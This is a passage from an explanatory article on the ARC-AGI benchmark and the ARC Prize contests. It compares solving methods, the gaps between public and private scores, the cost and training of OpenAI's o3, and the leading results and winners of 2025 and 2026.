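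Choosing better among the candidate answers could therefore have added up to 12 points, but even perfect choices would have raised the score to only 83.5%. On the other 66 tasks, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.5% or less in every version of the puzzle it searched. Lowering the threshold further would have found some of those answers too, but it would have required more computing and made the choice even harder. These figures are for the public tasks, on which the ARChitects did much better than on the private ones.

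### Methods that solve different tasks

Part of the shortfall may have come from using only one kind of method. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) won the top paper prize. In it, Li, Hu and colleagues trained the same kind of language model once for induction (writing a program) and once for transduction (writing the grid directly). Induction did better on tasks that need exact calculation or several steps, while transduction did better on tasks that depend on a loose visual impression.

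Franzen and colleagues report that induction alone solved 38% of the tasks on the public evaluation set and transduction alone solved 43%. Together they solved 56.75%. They would have covered 81% if they had never solved the same task, and about 65% if their successes were independent. So the two overlap considerably, but each solves many tasks that the other misses.

Program synthesis and direct prediction are also fairly easy to combine, because the solver can test a program on the examples before using its answer. Li and colleagues used the program's answer when the program passed this test and direct prediction when it failed. Akyürek and colleagues solved about 53% of the public evaluation set with test-time training alone, and 62.8% after adding Li and colleagues' models.

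The ARChitects reached 53.5% by transduction alone, which contradicts the organisers' conclusion that only a combination of methods could compete for the top scores. The organisers drew that conclusion because the best single-method entries scored about 40%. The ARChitects' 2025 version also beat both combinations on the public tasks.

Adding program search to the ARChitects' approach might still have raised their score. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested a similar combination. Their program search, which used no neural network, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. They then joined it to the system from NVARC, the 2025 winner, which had built on the ARChitects' code, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's public leaderboard. NVARC's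 official score was 24.03%, but on a different set of hidden tasks, so the 7.5-point difference only roughly indicates how much program search added.

### Were the hidden tasks harder?

The ARChitects scored 71.6% on public tasks and 53.5% on private ones, but with different versions of their program. *ARC Prize 2024* allows a closer comparison, because its reference list includes a score they achieved during the contest, 72.5 out of 100 public evaluation tasks. The private score was 19 points lower. With 100 tasks in each set, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This comparison assumes that the version that scored 72.5 had not trained on those public tasks, although the final contest model had.

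Six of the seven entries on ARC-AGI-Pub also did worse on hidden tasks than on public ones. Either harder hidden tasks or prior exposure to the public ones could explain this pattern. The organisers treat a gap of more than ten points as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a program has adapted to particular tasks and does worse on new ones. Akyürek and colleagues' entry had a gap of 15 points. Greenblatt's scores on the two sets were nearly equal, which suggests that difficulty alone does not explain the gaps.

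Whatever its cause, the gap can explain only part of the shortfall from 85%, because the best open programs also scored well below that on the public tasks.

Most of the other flaws that the organisers found in ARC-AGI-1 would have made high scores easier to reach. The 100 tasks in the private evaluation set had stayed the same since 2019, and four contests had used them. Participants had received about 10,000 scores on these tasks. Each score reveals a little about the hidden tasks, because a team can keep whatever changes raise its result.

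The organisers were also troubled that simple methods could solve so much of the set. The best program in the 2020 contest scored only 20%, but the entries between them solved 49% of the private tasks. Nearly all relied on brute-force search through combinations of simple grid operations. The organisers concluded that a large part of the test carried little information about progress towards AGI, and that a score of 49% had been "technically achievable" in 2020.

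That last claim goes too far, because the 49% counts a task as solved if any team got it right. A single program that ran all the 2020 entries would still have had to choose a few guesses from their different answers, and it would probably have scored less. But the organisers' broader point still holds. If brute force could find the answers to nearly half the tasks, a score in the forties was weak evidence of anything new.

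### OpenAI's o3

In the same report, first published on 6 December 2024 with the list of winners, the organisers wrote that five months without a winner was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Two weeks later, ARC Prize announced results for a preview of o3, an OpenAI language model trained to work through a problem in writing, often at great length, before it answers.

| o3 preview | Semi-private evaluation set | Public evaluation set |
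|---|---|---|
| Lower computing setting | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| Higher setting, 172 times the computing | 87.5% | 91.5% |

The lower setting cost about $17 a task on the public set, according to Franzen and colleagues. At the same rate, the higher setting would have cost around $2,900 a task. Kaggle entries cost about ten cents a task.

OpenAI could not have claimed the Grand Prize with o3. The contest had closed, and the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, which the rules did not allow. OpenAI also kept the model private, and nobody had run it on the private evaluation set.

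OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. This was normal for the contest, and the ARChitects had used more of the published tasks. But the training makes the result weaker evidence that o3 could handle unfamiliar puzzles in general.

If by a solution the organisers meant any AI system at all, o3 contradicted them two weeks later, and OpenAI had probably been developing it while they wrote. If they meant a cheap, open program that could win under the 2024 rules, o3 does not contradict them. Their reasoning was weak in either case, because the unclaimed $600,000 prize shows only that nobody who wanted it could win it under the rules. It is little evidence of what companies with larger budgets and no wish to publish could do.

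### A new idea or more computing?

The prize was based on the belief that progress towards AGI needed new ideas, so it matters how o3 got its score. The organisers credit a new idea, and ARC Prize (2025) ranked the arrival of AI reasoning systems alongside the invention of large language models. The budget figures partly support this view. An ARC-AGI-Pub entry that spent its full $10,000 on the 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks had $20 for each, slightly more than o3 cost per task at its lower setting. Yet o3 scored 22 points higher than Berman on the same semi-private tasks, a difference that more computing at test time can't explain. More computing during training might explain it, but OpenAI did not disclose how much it used.

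The last step past 85% did come from more computing power. The same model's score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling. The organisers had projected a faster gain for Greenblatt's method, though from a much lower starting point.

The cost then fell quickly. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at less than $12 a task. A high score no longer required enormous spending on each task, which suggests that the models themselves had improved.

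Some of that improvement may be specific to ARC. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that AI companies now tune their systems to the test. In its technical report on the 2025 contest, ARC Prize makes the related criticism that reasoning models do well only where their training has covered the relevant knowledge. As an example, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a task as plain numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, translated the numbers into the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, such as green for 3. The model had evidently been trained on ARC material, so the format was no longer new to it, though this does not show that it had seen the hidden tasks.

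### The record in December 2026

Commercial models have since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all have 98.5%. Of the 37 entries from June to November 2026 with an ARC-AGI-1 score, 31 are above 85%. Ten have exactly 98.5%, which may mean that every leading model fails the same one or two puzzles, or that those puzzles contain mistakes.

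Much smaller models have passed 85% as well. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with about three times as many weights as the ARChitects' model, scored 87.5% in August 2026.

The contest has used ARC-AGI-2 since 2025. The same models also do well on it, with GPT-6.2 scoring 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 93.8%. Contest entrants cannot use them because ARC Prize still bars internet access during the evaluation. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a limit of 12 hours for 240 tasks on four Nvidia L4 processors. That leaves three minutes per task, down from seven in 2024, but on far more capable hardware.

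The 2026 results came out on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the ARC-AGI-2 private evaluation set, according to Paktechstan's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). That is nearly four times the 2025 winner's score. Tufa Labs, which owns MindsAI, came second. Four teams shared the $150,000 bonus for passing 85%. All the winning programs are open source and run offline.

EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, which no longer required a score of 85%. In March, ARC Prize had promised the Grand Prize to the top scorer because this was the last year of ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle. By June, ARC Prize had changed it to the award for the best written account.

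Chen's result shows that a program can pass 85% offline and under a time limit, on puzzles harder than those of 2024. Neither news report explains how the program works or which model it started from, so it is not yet clear how much of the improvement came from new ideas, better downloadable models or faster machines. A downloadable model the size of Qwen3.8-27B, which scored only 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, would probably not have been enough on its own. Paktechstan also mentions a model that its developers trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, about a hundredth of the size of the ARChitects' model. It scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.
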